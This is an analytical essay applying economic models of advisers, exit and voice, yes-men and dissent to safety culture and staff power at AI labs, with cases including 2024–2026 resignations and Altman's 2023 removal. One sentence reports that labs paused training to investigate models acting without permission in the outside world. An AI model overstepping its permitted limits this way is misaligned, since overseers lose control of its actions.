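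Che and Kartik (2009) model this problem in *Opinions as Incentives*. A decision-maker consults an adviser, and both want a decision that fits the facts. They differ only in their opinions about what the facts probably are. The adviser is more likely to find evidence if she works harder, and she can hide what she finds but can't falsify it.

An executive might rate a new model at 50 on a scale of danger while his tester rates it at 60. Both would give a test result the same weight as their existing opinion. The tester expects a result of about 60, which would move the executive to 55, so she has a reason to run a demanding test. A tester who also started at 50 would expect the result, on average, to leave the executive's rating unchanged. She would still value the information, but she wouldn't have the added motive of changing his mind.

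The drawback is that the worried tester won't always report what she finds. Suppose the result is 40. If she reports it, the executive will move to 45 and she will move to 50. If she says nothing and he suspects nothing, he will stay at 50, which is where she now thinks he should be. She therefore hides a reassuring result, even though she has no selfish motive and wants the same outcome he does.

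An executive who understands this will grow suspicious when a worried tester brings him no evidence, and will lower his estimate of the danger. Che and Kartik call this response prejudice, although it is rational. It gives the tester another reason to search for evidence, since she needs it to be taken seriously.

Che and Kartik found that a decision-maker should choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least a little from his own. When the difference is small, she hides almost none of her results, and he gains more from her extra effort than he loses from what she hides. A small difference in what the two people want has no such guaranteed benefit, because the adviser has no reason to expect the evidence to move him toward what she wants. A lab that followed this advice would hire testers who share its purpose but doubt its opinions. This supports hiring for a mission, as long as recruiters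 don't also require applicants to share the lab's confidence in its models.

Their model also gives a reason not to reward trusted testers with more authority. An adviser who makes the decision herself no longer has to persuade anyone or overcome suspicion, so she may search less. A testing team that has to convince an executive could therefore be more diligent than one that can block a release itself. However, this depends on the executive weighing evidence honestly, as the one in the model always does. An executive who wants to launch regardless would waste the team's work.

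Where the testers sit in the organisation matters too. OpenAI merged its safety staff into its research organisation, and one stated reason, quoted by The Next Web, was a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Testers who work alongside the builders can influence a model early, while changes are easier to make. But in Van den Steen's model, shared experience is one way employees come to hold the same beliefs, so the merger could gradually remove the differences of opinion that make testers search for problems.

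### When a mission turns into the leader's opinion

A lab's description of its mission often mixes a goal with a theory of how to reach it. Anthropic asks its staff to act for the good of humanity, which is a goal. It also asks them to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which AI developers compete to build the safest systems. That is partly a prediction about how rival companies will behave. A candidate could fully share the goal and still think that competition between labs makes AI more dangerous. If interviewers rejected her for that, they would be selecting for agreement with the company's strategy. Anthropic's careers page doesn't establish that interviewers do this, and the company tells staff to assume good intentions "even in disagreement".

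Someone also has to interpret the mission when it supports both sides of a dispute. Before a contested release, one employee may sincerely argue that humanity benefits from a delay that protects the public, while another argues just as sincerely that it benefits from a model that will help to cure diseases. If the chief executive always settles the matter, and staff who lose such arguments come to look uncommitted, commitment to the mission has become loyalty to the chief executive. A useful check is whether the lab hires and promotes people who want the stated goal but expect the current plan to fail. Paul Christiano's appointment to the safety committee of OpenAI's board passes that test, though a board member depends far less on the chief executive than an employee does.

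Even if a lab never rejects anyone for having doubts, its doubters may learn to hide them. Li and Van den Steen start from the fact that people have to infer their colleagues' beliefs from behaviour. In a firm where most people share a belief, someone who doesn't will act as though he does to fit in. He may also criticise colleagues who voice the doubts he privately has, because staying silent while others criticise them could give him away. The leader then sees more agreement than there is. This also helps explain why a culture can change suddenly, since many of its apparent supporters were never convinced.

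Their paper is only partly formal and doesn't test its argument on data, but its conditions fit AI labs fairly well. Such pressure is more likely in organisations that people badly want to belong to, and for behaviour that requires little sacrifice from the individual. A researcher who believes a model could cause mass deaths would find it very hard to stay silent, so the pressure should affect grave objections less than small ones. But a grave danger may first appear as a handful of odd test results, which researchers could easily let pass.

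### The reply from a cautious leader

A leader who takes the dangers seriously can use the same forces well. She can hire people who expect powerful models to go wrong, give them room to investigate, and trust them with what they find. A culture survives turnover, so a successor more eager to launch products would inherit a staff inclined to resist. The economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson reached a compatible conclusion in *Organizational Dynamics*, that a strong culture helps when it lets leaders delegate more authority and does harm when it fits poorly with the organisation's objectives.

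This is a serious answer to the claim that selection by a leader always weakens safety, but a cautious culture also has blind spots. Staff who all fear losing control of a superhuman system may overlook a chatbot that worsens its users' mental illness. They may also skip tests of their favourite safeguard because they are all sure it works.

The protection also depends on what the leader selected for. Suppose she later decides, under pressure from investors or rivals, that releasing a risky model is responsible. Employees she chose for their concern about danger will ask what evidence changed her mind, but those she chose for their faith in her judgement will probably change theirs too.

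## The case that scarce staff keep leaders in check by leaving or organising

A chief executive who hires for loyalty or shared purpose still has to keep the people she hires. Few researchers know how to train a leading AI model, and a lab that loses many of them will fall behind its rivals. Its leader may therefore listen to safety objections she would rather not hear, because ignoring them could lead to a walkout. She also has less freedom to hire only agreeable people, since any able researcher she turns away can go to a competitor.

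Resignations can weaken the check on leaders, because the people most willing to resign over safety are often the most willing to argue about it. When they leave, the leader loses critics as well as skilled researchers.

### How the chance to leave affects complaints

Hirschman described both effects in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though lorries competed for its freight. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing their business put little pressure on its managers to improve. He saw a similar pattern in American public schools, where the parents who would have fought hardest against a school's decline were the first to move their children to private ones.

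The chance to leave makes people less willing to complain, because going elsewhere is easier than arguing, so a researcher with three job offers may not bother. But it also makes managers take complaints more seriously, because the person complaining might quit. They can ignore a researcher whom no other lab would hire. Hirschman concluded that complaining works best when people can leave but don't find it too easy.

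Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, can lead staff to argue rather than leave. He meant attachment to an organisation, including the hope of fixing it from within, not obedience to its leader. An attached researcher stays longer than a less attached colleague would, and she uses the time to press her case. Her managers also take her threat to resign more seriously, because they know she would not leave lightly.

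Attachment can also keep people in an organisation too long. Hirschman considered organisations whose failures harm even people who leave, such as a government fighting a disastrous war. An official may stay to prevent something worse, and staying seems more important as things deteriorate. Hirschman had in mind the officials who doubted President Lyndon Johnson's policy in Vietnam but did not resign in protest. Their colleagues came to expect their dissent and discount it. A safety researcher faces the same temptation to stay, since leaving a lab does not protect her from the models it builds.

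### What staff gain by organising

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) recasts Hirschman's argument as a bargaining problem. A leader and her staff disagree about a policy, x, between 0 and 1. The staff receive x and the leader receives 1 − x. In a lab, x might be the share of the staff's safety demands that the leader accepts. If the staff leave, they receive S and the leader receives L. S + L is less than 1, so both sides can do better by agreeing.

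Staff who have not organised can only accept the leader's offer or go. She offers just enough to keep them:

x = S.

If they pay a cost, c, to organise, they can bargain as a group. Gehlbach assumed that the two sides then split equally whatever they save by avoiding a walkout, which gives

x = (1 + S − L)/2.

Organising is worth the trouble when the improvement in policy exceeds its cost:

c < (1 − S − L)/2.

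The table applies these formulas to four invented groups of staff.

| | S | L | Policy if they don't organise | Policy if they do | Gain from organising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Staff with better jobs elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Staff who are harder to replace | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Staff with both advantages | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

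Suppose that staff organise only if doing so gains them more than 0.15. Ordinary staff would gain more than that, so they organise. Staff with better jobs elsewhere don't, because the leader must already offer them 0.5 to keep them and bargaining would add only 0.1. They get the same policy as the organised ordinary staff without complaining, so an observer who counted complaints would badly underestimate their power.

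Staff who are harder to replace have more reason to organise, because a walkout would hurt the leader more. Gehlbach described the opposite case in Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with months of unpaid wages. Many worked for the dominant employer in their town, which had little to fear if they left, so they could expect to gain little by striking.

A shortage of AI researchers improves their job offers and makes them harder to replace. In Gehlbach's model, this increases their influence whether or not they organise. But they become more likely to organise only if the shortage harms the leader's position more than it improves their own prospects elsewhere. In the last row of the table, the two changes cancel out, so the scarce staff have the same reason to organise as ordinary staff but win much more when they do.

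The model also separates two kinds of attachment. One makes leaving more painful, which lowers S, and Gehlbach likened it to a tax on exit. Suppose staff with good jobs elsewhere become so attached to their lab that S falls from 0.5 to 0.3. They now organise and win a policy of 0.5, but they had that policy before without organising, so the lab is no safer. The other kind makes speaking up easier, which lowers c, like a subsidy for voice. If c instead fell to 0.05 for the same staff, they would organise and raise the policy from 0.5 to 0.6. Hirschman's follow-up article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), says that people can find speaking up rewarding in itself, which could be one reason for a low c.

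Commitment to a lab's mission could strengthen or weaken the check that staff place on leaders. A leader who knows that a researcher would put up with almost anything to stay near the most advanced models can offer her less. In the model that Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) present in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, people who stay and keep quiet may look loyal but are powerless to do anything else.

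Gehlbach found that a leader always benefits from making it harder for people to organise, but not always from making it harder for them to leave. When people can leave easily, she has to offer them more, but they are also less likely to organise against her. East Germany's communist government encouraged some of its most vocal critics to emigrate while keeping protest dangerous for everyone else. A chief executive could do something similar, though much gentler, by offering her critics generous terms to leave quietly.

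Nobody ever leaves in Gehlbach's model, because all the staff are alike and the leader knows exactly what will keep them. Real resignations happen because people differ and leaders misjudge them. Gehlbach acknowledged both omissions, and also that the leader and staff in his model already know the facts and want different things. That assumption matters for safety, because an objection may tell a leader something she would want to know.

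### The bargaining power of AI researchers

There is strong evidence that AI researchers are scarce. An AI technologist quoted in the Brookings commentary guessed that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though according to the commentary the number had since grown. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition between labs had driven the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even such high pay doesn't reliably keep people. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost two of its best-known researchers to rivals in a single month of 2026. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, went to Anthropic.

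Scarcity gives researchers leverage, but they can use it for things other than safety. A leader who fears losing someone can offer more money, more computing power or a better title, and most of these are easier to grant than a delayed release. The leverage also belongs mainly to people who make models more capable. A tester who finds faults may be just as hard to replace, but an executive impatient to launch might not mind losing her. And staff sometimes use their leverage to support a leader, as when OpenAI employees threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the board brought back Altman.

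In July 2026, employees of rival labs showed that they could act together. More than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon accelerate AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

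The letter is better evidence that researchers can organise than that they can restrain their employers. The signatories asked nothing of their own labs and did not threaten to leave. They argued that competition discourages any single company from slowing down. Many of their leaders agreed, and Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

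Staff may have persuaded their leaders to support the idea, or the leaders may have welcomed a letter that put the burden on governments. Either way, signing it required little courage, so it is surprising that 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously on the first day, according to akrolsmir's copy. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online. But if many were worried about their employers, researchers feel less secure than might be expected from their salaries.

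The campaigns that Curi described come closer to a real test, because the staff wanted something their leaders were not already doing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees said they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

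An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but attributed the company's policy shift to how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the labs told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash and recent safety incidents, and were trying to shape rules they now saw as inevitable. Employees have reason to exaggerate their influence, but some of the testimony comes from people with no reason to flatter them. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

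All of these concessions concerned politics and public policy, and none delayed a model or changed how the company tested one. Either would have hurt the company far more in competition with its rivals. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni the day before Curi's article appeared.

Researchers may not keep this power for long. Axios reported that some of them believe time is running short before AI automates much of their work. In Gehlbach's terms, automation would worsen their prospects elsewhere and make them easier to replace, so they would win less whether they organised or not. Expecting this gives a chief executive a reason to stall and staff a reason to ask for lasting changes now.

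### Resignations over safety, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members elsewhere. By the end of the month, it had announced a Safety and Security Committee whose first members included Altman, and Leike had joined Anthropic.

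The timing suggests that the resignation put pressure on OpenAI, though the company may already have been planning the committee. OpenAI did not say until September that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The loss to OpenAI was immediate, since it no longer had a separate team for the problem Leike worked on and Leike had joined one of its main competitors.

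A few weeks after he left, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that they said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Such agreements stop a departing researcher from giving reasons that might prompt her colleagues to speak, so her resignation only removes a critic from the lab.

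Later departures from OpenAI are harder to classify. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024 to do independent policy research. He warned that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it broke up his team. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left the following month and later said that the pace of AI development terrified him. Neither man left over a specific decision that the company could have reversed to keep him. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that researchers responsible for safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week.

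Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew the most attention, did not work on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving because "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

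Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. Giving up that money made his sincerity easier to believe. Unvested equity is also one way labs make it expensive to leave, and a researcher with the same doubts and a mortgage might have waited.

Several colleagues publicly backed Coxon and kept their jobs at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob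 Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) described a flood of internal messages.

Amodei didn't dispute the warning either. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and notes that he then published a plan to keep building. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have been afraid to tell the chief executive that AI is dangerous, and he already believed it. But Coxon did not persuade the company to stop racing, as he had wanted.

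By then, Nolan wrote, growing alarm among researchers had helped lead both companies to take steps to pause training while they investigated how their models came to act without permission in the outside world. Coxon's resignation can't have caused those steps, because it came after them. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model on 28 August. Gehlbach advised judging exit and voice by the policy that results. By that standard, the resignations since 2024 have produced far more public agreement than restraint.

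### How resignations can drain a lab of critics

Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 30 of whom are worried about its safety. Each year 25% of the worried staff and 10% of the others leave, and the lab replaces them all. In the first year it loses 7.5 worried employees and 7 others. If 15% of the 14.5 replacements are worried, the lab gains only about two worried employees and ends the year with fewer than 25 of them.

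If W is the number of worried staff and h is the worried share of new hires, the number a year later is

0.75W + h(10 + 0.15W).

Repeating this step gives the results in the first row of the table. The other rows change the hiring, the leaving rates or both. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Worried share after three years | Worried share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Worried staff leave faster; 15% of hires are worried | 17% | 7% |
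| Worried staff leave faster; 30% of hires are worried | 22% | 15% |
| Everyone leaves at 10%; 15% of hires are worried | 26% | 15% |
| Everyone leaves at 10%; 30% of hires are worried | 30% | 30% |

In this calculation, the share of worried staff falls by half even if the chief executive hires the same mix of people the lab started with, because worried staff leave faster. She could therefore end up with a compliant staff without ever considering anyone's opinions, though an observer might accuse her of hiring for agreement. To keep the share at 30%, about 52% of her hires would have to be worried.

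Hiring matters more when a lab is growing. If the lab in the first row doubled in size during its first year, and 15% of all its new staff were worried, the worried share would drop to about 20% in that year alone.

What new recruits believe is uncertain. The Brookings commentary suggested that when researchers resign because they lack influence, others take their place, "often with similar ideas". But Axios reported that Amodei was concerned about people joining Anthropic for the money and not the mission. That motive has probably grown stronger now that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public.

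The calculation also assumes that nobody changes their mind. If 5% of the unworried staff who stayed became worried each year, the long-run share in the first row would be 22% instead of 7%. A shift of that size could easily happen in a year when models break out of their tests. Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, either people grow more worried as they learn more, or worried people don't leave much faster than others. Either would weaken the drain argument, though Marks was giving an impression, not survey results.

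If 30 worried employees become 17, each must be about 1.7 times as likely to object for the number of objections to stay the same. A public resignation might achieve that for a while by showing people that their colleagues share their doubts. Gehlbach cited research by Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim on East Germany in 1989, which found that protest was more common in places with more emigration, but less common where a great many people had left. A few well-publicised resignations could therefore embolden a lab's remaining staff, while a steady outflow could discourage them.

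When a researcher leaves one lab, another may gain their expertise. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he could continue working on the same problem. If worried researchers keep moving to the labs they consider most careful, those labs will hear more objections and the least careful ones will hear fewer. That would be bad for everyone else if the least careful lab is the most likely to cause a disaster.

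### Data that would show which effect is stronger

Labs could measure how many safety-worried staff they lose by confidentially asking employees how worried they are about safety, asking new recruits the same question in their first week, and recording who leaves over the following years. An outside evaluator would have to hold the answers, since few people would be frank with an employer who could read them. These records would replace the invented figures of 25%, 10% and 15% with real ones, and repeating the survey would show how many people change their minds.

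The effect of resignations is hard to measure because labs often face a resignation, a scandal and a new law in the same month. Researchers could compare teams within a lab. If scarce staff restrain leaders, teams whose members get the most offers from rivals should win more delays, safeguards and extra tests than equally worried teams whose members get few offers. If the teams with the most offers win only higher pay, their leverage does little for safety. The comparison has to include private requests, because the most powerful employees may get what they want without a public dispute.

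Comparing the number of objections per worried employee before and after a well-known colleague resigns would show whether the departure emboldened or discouraged those who stayed. Six months of records would be more informative than the first week, when everyone is talking about the resignation. Outsiders can use public career profiles to trace where former staff go, but they can't identify the worried ones by job title. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, so a count of departures from safety teams would have missed him.

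## Whether the head of an AI lab is in an autocrat's position

The models of insecure rulers only partly fit an AI lab. Senior staff can help oust the lab's head, but courts enforce many of a company's promises, and Egorov and Sonin themselves consider unreliable promises a milder problem in firms than in autocracies.

### What a chief executive can lose and promise

A board can dismiss a chief executive with a vote, so she is easier to remove than most dictators. She also has less to lose, since she usually keeps her shares and investors may back her next company. By Egorov and Sonin's logic, having less to lose should make her more willing than a dictator to appoint people who are good at judging danger. This difference shrinks if she believes that her work will decide humanity's future and that her successor would be reckless, because she may then value the post far more than its pay.

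A chief executive's subordinates can help the board because directors meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know from executives. A director who suspects that the chief executive is misleading the board needs someone inside to supply the evidence. Unlike a vizier who helps the enemy, an executive who warns the board is not committing treason, because the board is the chief executive's employer. A leader who avoided hiring people willing to warn the board would leave it unable to supervise her.

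The comparison is weakest when it comes to promises. A chief executive can put an able deputy's salary, shares and severance pay into a contract, and the deputy can collect what the company owes him even if the two fall out.

Some promises that matter for safety are never written into a contract, though. Lazzaro (2024) noted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that OpenAI never gave the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever the resources it had promised. They could resign over this, but they had little hope of persuading a judge to order more computing power. Contracts can also work against people who object. OpenAI had made employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company.

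A lab can end up with deferential or weak staff even when nobody is plotting against its head. Economists have shown how this can happen in ordinary firms.

### Why staff repeat what the boss already thinks

Employees may echo a boss even when she sincerely wants the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) traced this to subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor judges work by her own impression because she has no objective measure of it.

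The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number, X. In a lab, X might be the chance that criminals will seriously misuse a new model. The boss has her own rough estimate, B, and a tester can produce a better one, S, by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true X, she can check the tester's effort only by comparing S with B. Careful work should usually produce an estimate near B, so she pays more when the two are close.

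The tester then earns most by reporting her best guess of B. If she has no idea what the boss thinks, that guess is her honest estimate of X, since both are estimating the same thing. Any hint about B moves her best guess towards it. Suppose the boss privately puts the chance of misuse at 2% and the tester's work points to 10%. A tester who has heard the boss call the model safe will see that a report of 3% would look careful and a report of 10% would look like a mistake. Larger bonuses for accuracy would only give her more reason to study the boss. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest.

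Forecasts of catastrophe fit this model well, because nobody can check a 2% estimate by waiting to see what happens. Test results fit it less well. If an AI system answers four of sixty weapons requests, a colleague can run the same requests again, and the tester's pay need not depend on the boss's impression. The pressure to conform should therefore fall mostly on judgements about what a result means.

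Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed Prendergast's conclusion by showing that an optimally designed contract can make the worker both try hard and report truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from poorly designed contracts, which a lab could change.

*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection. The boss in the model should hide her opinion until the reports are in, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. One explanation in the post is that these bosses have bosses too, who compare a manager's opinions with those of his staff and think less of him if they differ. Heads of AI labs often publish their opinions about AI risk, so their employees rarely have to guess them. Staff who want to please a chief executive may therefore understate the danger or, if she is known to be worried, overstate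 it.

### Why a weak manager hires weaker staff

A manager may fear the people below him more than anyone above. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) models a firm in which a top executive appoints a manager and the manager hires a worker. If the worker turns out to be more capable than the manager, she will try to tell the top executive, hoping to get the manager's job. Her message gets through with probability φ (phi), which measures how openly staff can talk to people above their own boss.

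The top executive dismisses the manager if the team's project fails or if the message arrives. A weak manager's project succeeds with probability q₁ if he hires an able worker and q₂ if he hires a weak one. The manager therefore keeps his job with probability (1 − φ)q₁ with the able worker and q₂ with the weak one. The table uses invented values of 40% for q₁ and 20% for q₂.

| Chance that an able worker's message gets through (φ) | Manager keeps his job with an able worker | Manager keeps his job with a weak worker |
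|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 10% | 20% |

An able worker helps a less able manager when communication is closed, because she makes the project more likely to succeed. Once φ exceeds 50%, he is safer with a worker who has nothing to reveal. An able manager doesn't face this problem, because no worker can show that she is better than he is.

In Friebel and Raith's model, the firm itself cuts off communication by telling employees to speak only to their immediate boss, so that managers feel safe enough to hire able people. Friebel and Raith proved that closing communication completely can be more profitable than opening it completely if the firm has no control over managers' hiring, gains nothing else from openness, and cares no more about the future than the present. Under complete openness, a weak manager deliberately hires a weak worker, so the top executive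 hears nothing anyway.

An AI lab also has a safety reason to let staff bypass their managers, because their messages may concern a dangerous model. But a lab that opens a line to its board while leaving hiring to managers who fear being replaced may slowly lose the people who would have used it. Friebel and Raith considered other remedies, including closer checks on hiring and severance pay for managers who lose their jobs to a subordinate. They also found that the problem shrinks when a dismissed manager can earn nearly as much elsewhere, as many managers at AI labs probably can.

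The cited evidence from real firms is suggestive at best. In a survey of 305 firms, only 9% let employees formally appraise their bosses, but firms could avoid such appraisals for many reasons, including the chance that managers would punish a bad rating.

### How possible disagreement makes a leader use evidence

Staff can restrain a leader without speaking up if she expects them to work half-heartedly on a plan they dislike. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models this effect. A decision-maker with private evidence chooses between two projects, and an implementer carries out her choice. The project succeeds only if she chooses the right one and the implementer works hard.

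Suppose an executive prefers to launch a model now. A successful launch is worth 2 to her and a successful delay is worth 1. Her evidence, which is right 70% of the time, favours delay. If staff trust her orders, they will work hard with a probability of 70% on a plan they like and 35% on one they don't. Let β be the chance that they share her taste for launching. Following the evidence is worth

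0.7 × [0.35β + 0.7(1 − β)] × 1,

and launching anyway is worth

0.3 × [0.7β + 0.35(1 − β)] × 2.

She ignores the evidence and launches if β is above about 62%, and delays if it is below. At 90%, launching is worth about 0.40 to her and delaying about 0.27. At 50%, launching is worth about 0.32 and delaying about 0.37.

The mixed staff also have more reason to believe her. When she orders a launch, they know she would have ordered a delay if the evidence had favored one. Like-minded staff can't infer this, because with them she would have launched regardless. But like-minded staff work harder on a launch because they like the idea. Landier and colleagues concluded that disagreement helps most when the decision-maker knows much that the implementer doesn't, and agreement helps most when enthusiasm matters more.

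That condition limits what the model implies for safety testing, where the staff often know more than the executive. The model applies better to the engineers who carry out a release plan, if the executive has seen test results or learned about rivals' plans and the engineers have not. The implementer in the model also never reports anything, so the result is about how a leader uses warnings she has already received.

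In a companion study, the same economists found that companies perform better when more of their top executives were appointed before the chief executive, though they cautioned that the result could have other explanations. Such executives are scarce at AI labs run by their founders, but a co-founder may be nearly as independent. At OpenAI in 2023, Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member.

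### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He was in a Las Vegas hotel when Sutskever told him on a video call, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take him back. This case offers more evidence than any other of what senior staff do when the head of a lab may be removed.

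The board announced that it had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later testified that there was no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She had said earlier that he did not tell the board about the release of ChatGPT and gave it inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". If she is right, the board lacked facts it needed to judge a safety objection, though the dispute was not about stopping a particular model.

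Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, defended Altman. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", according to Lazzaro. That is evidence of how he treated the new board after a crisis, but little evidence of what he had told the old one. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety.

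Senior colleagues supplied much of the case against Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described testimony by Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had also discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the board's request, he prepared a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified in a deposition that he sent it only to the independent directors because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear.

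Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's document came from Murati. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports her own sworn testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's document included a similar accusation, but he admitted that he had relied on Murati's account and had not spoken to the lawyer concerned. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

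All this testimony came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. Altman told the court that he was honest and disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk had asked for Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to be removed from their leadership roles. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether the board had been right in 2023.

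The staff decided the outcome. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever also signed, and testified in his deposition that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI's destruction would betray its mission, and Toner replying that allowing it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that was wrong at the time, although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right.

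A year later, most of the people who had acted against Altman had lost their positions.

| | Role in November 2023 | Position in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director, removed and reinstated | Chief executive and director |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board; quit in protest and returned | President |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director; voted for removal, then signed the letter | Left OpenAI in May 2024 |
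| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer; supplied evidence, served briefly as interim chief executive, signed the letter | Left OpenAI in autumn 2024 |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors who voted for removal | Left the board when Altman returned |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director who voted for removal | Still a director |

### Loyalty or staff power

These events fit the argument that leaders need loyal subordinates. Sutskever and Murati, the two executives who knew Altman's conduct best, were able to help the board against him, as Egorov and Sonin's model would predict, and both were gone within a year. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, had resigned in protest on the night of Altman's removal. An observer could easily see his promotion as a reward, but another chief executive might well have chosen him too, since he had led the development of GPT-4 and Sutskever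 praised his research leadership on leaving. Sutskever and Murati may also have wanted to go, and Murati now runs her own lab.

The events of November 2023 fit the argument about scarce staff equally well. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without researchers, and Microsoft's offer gave those researchers somewhere to go as a group. In Gehlbach's terms, they were already organised and would have left the board with almost nothing. Employees who can leave restrain whoever opposes them. This time that was the board, so the researchers used their power to free a leader from supervision.

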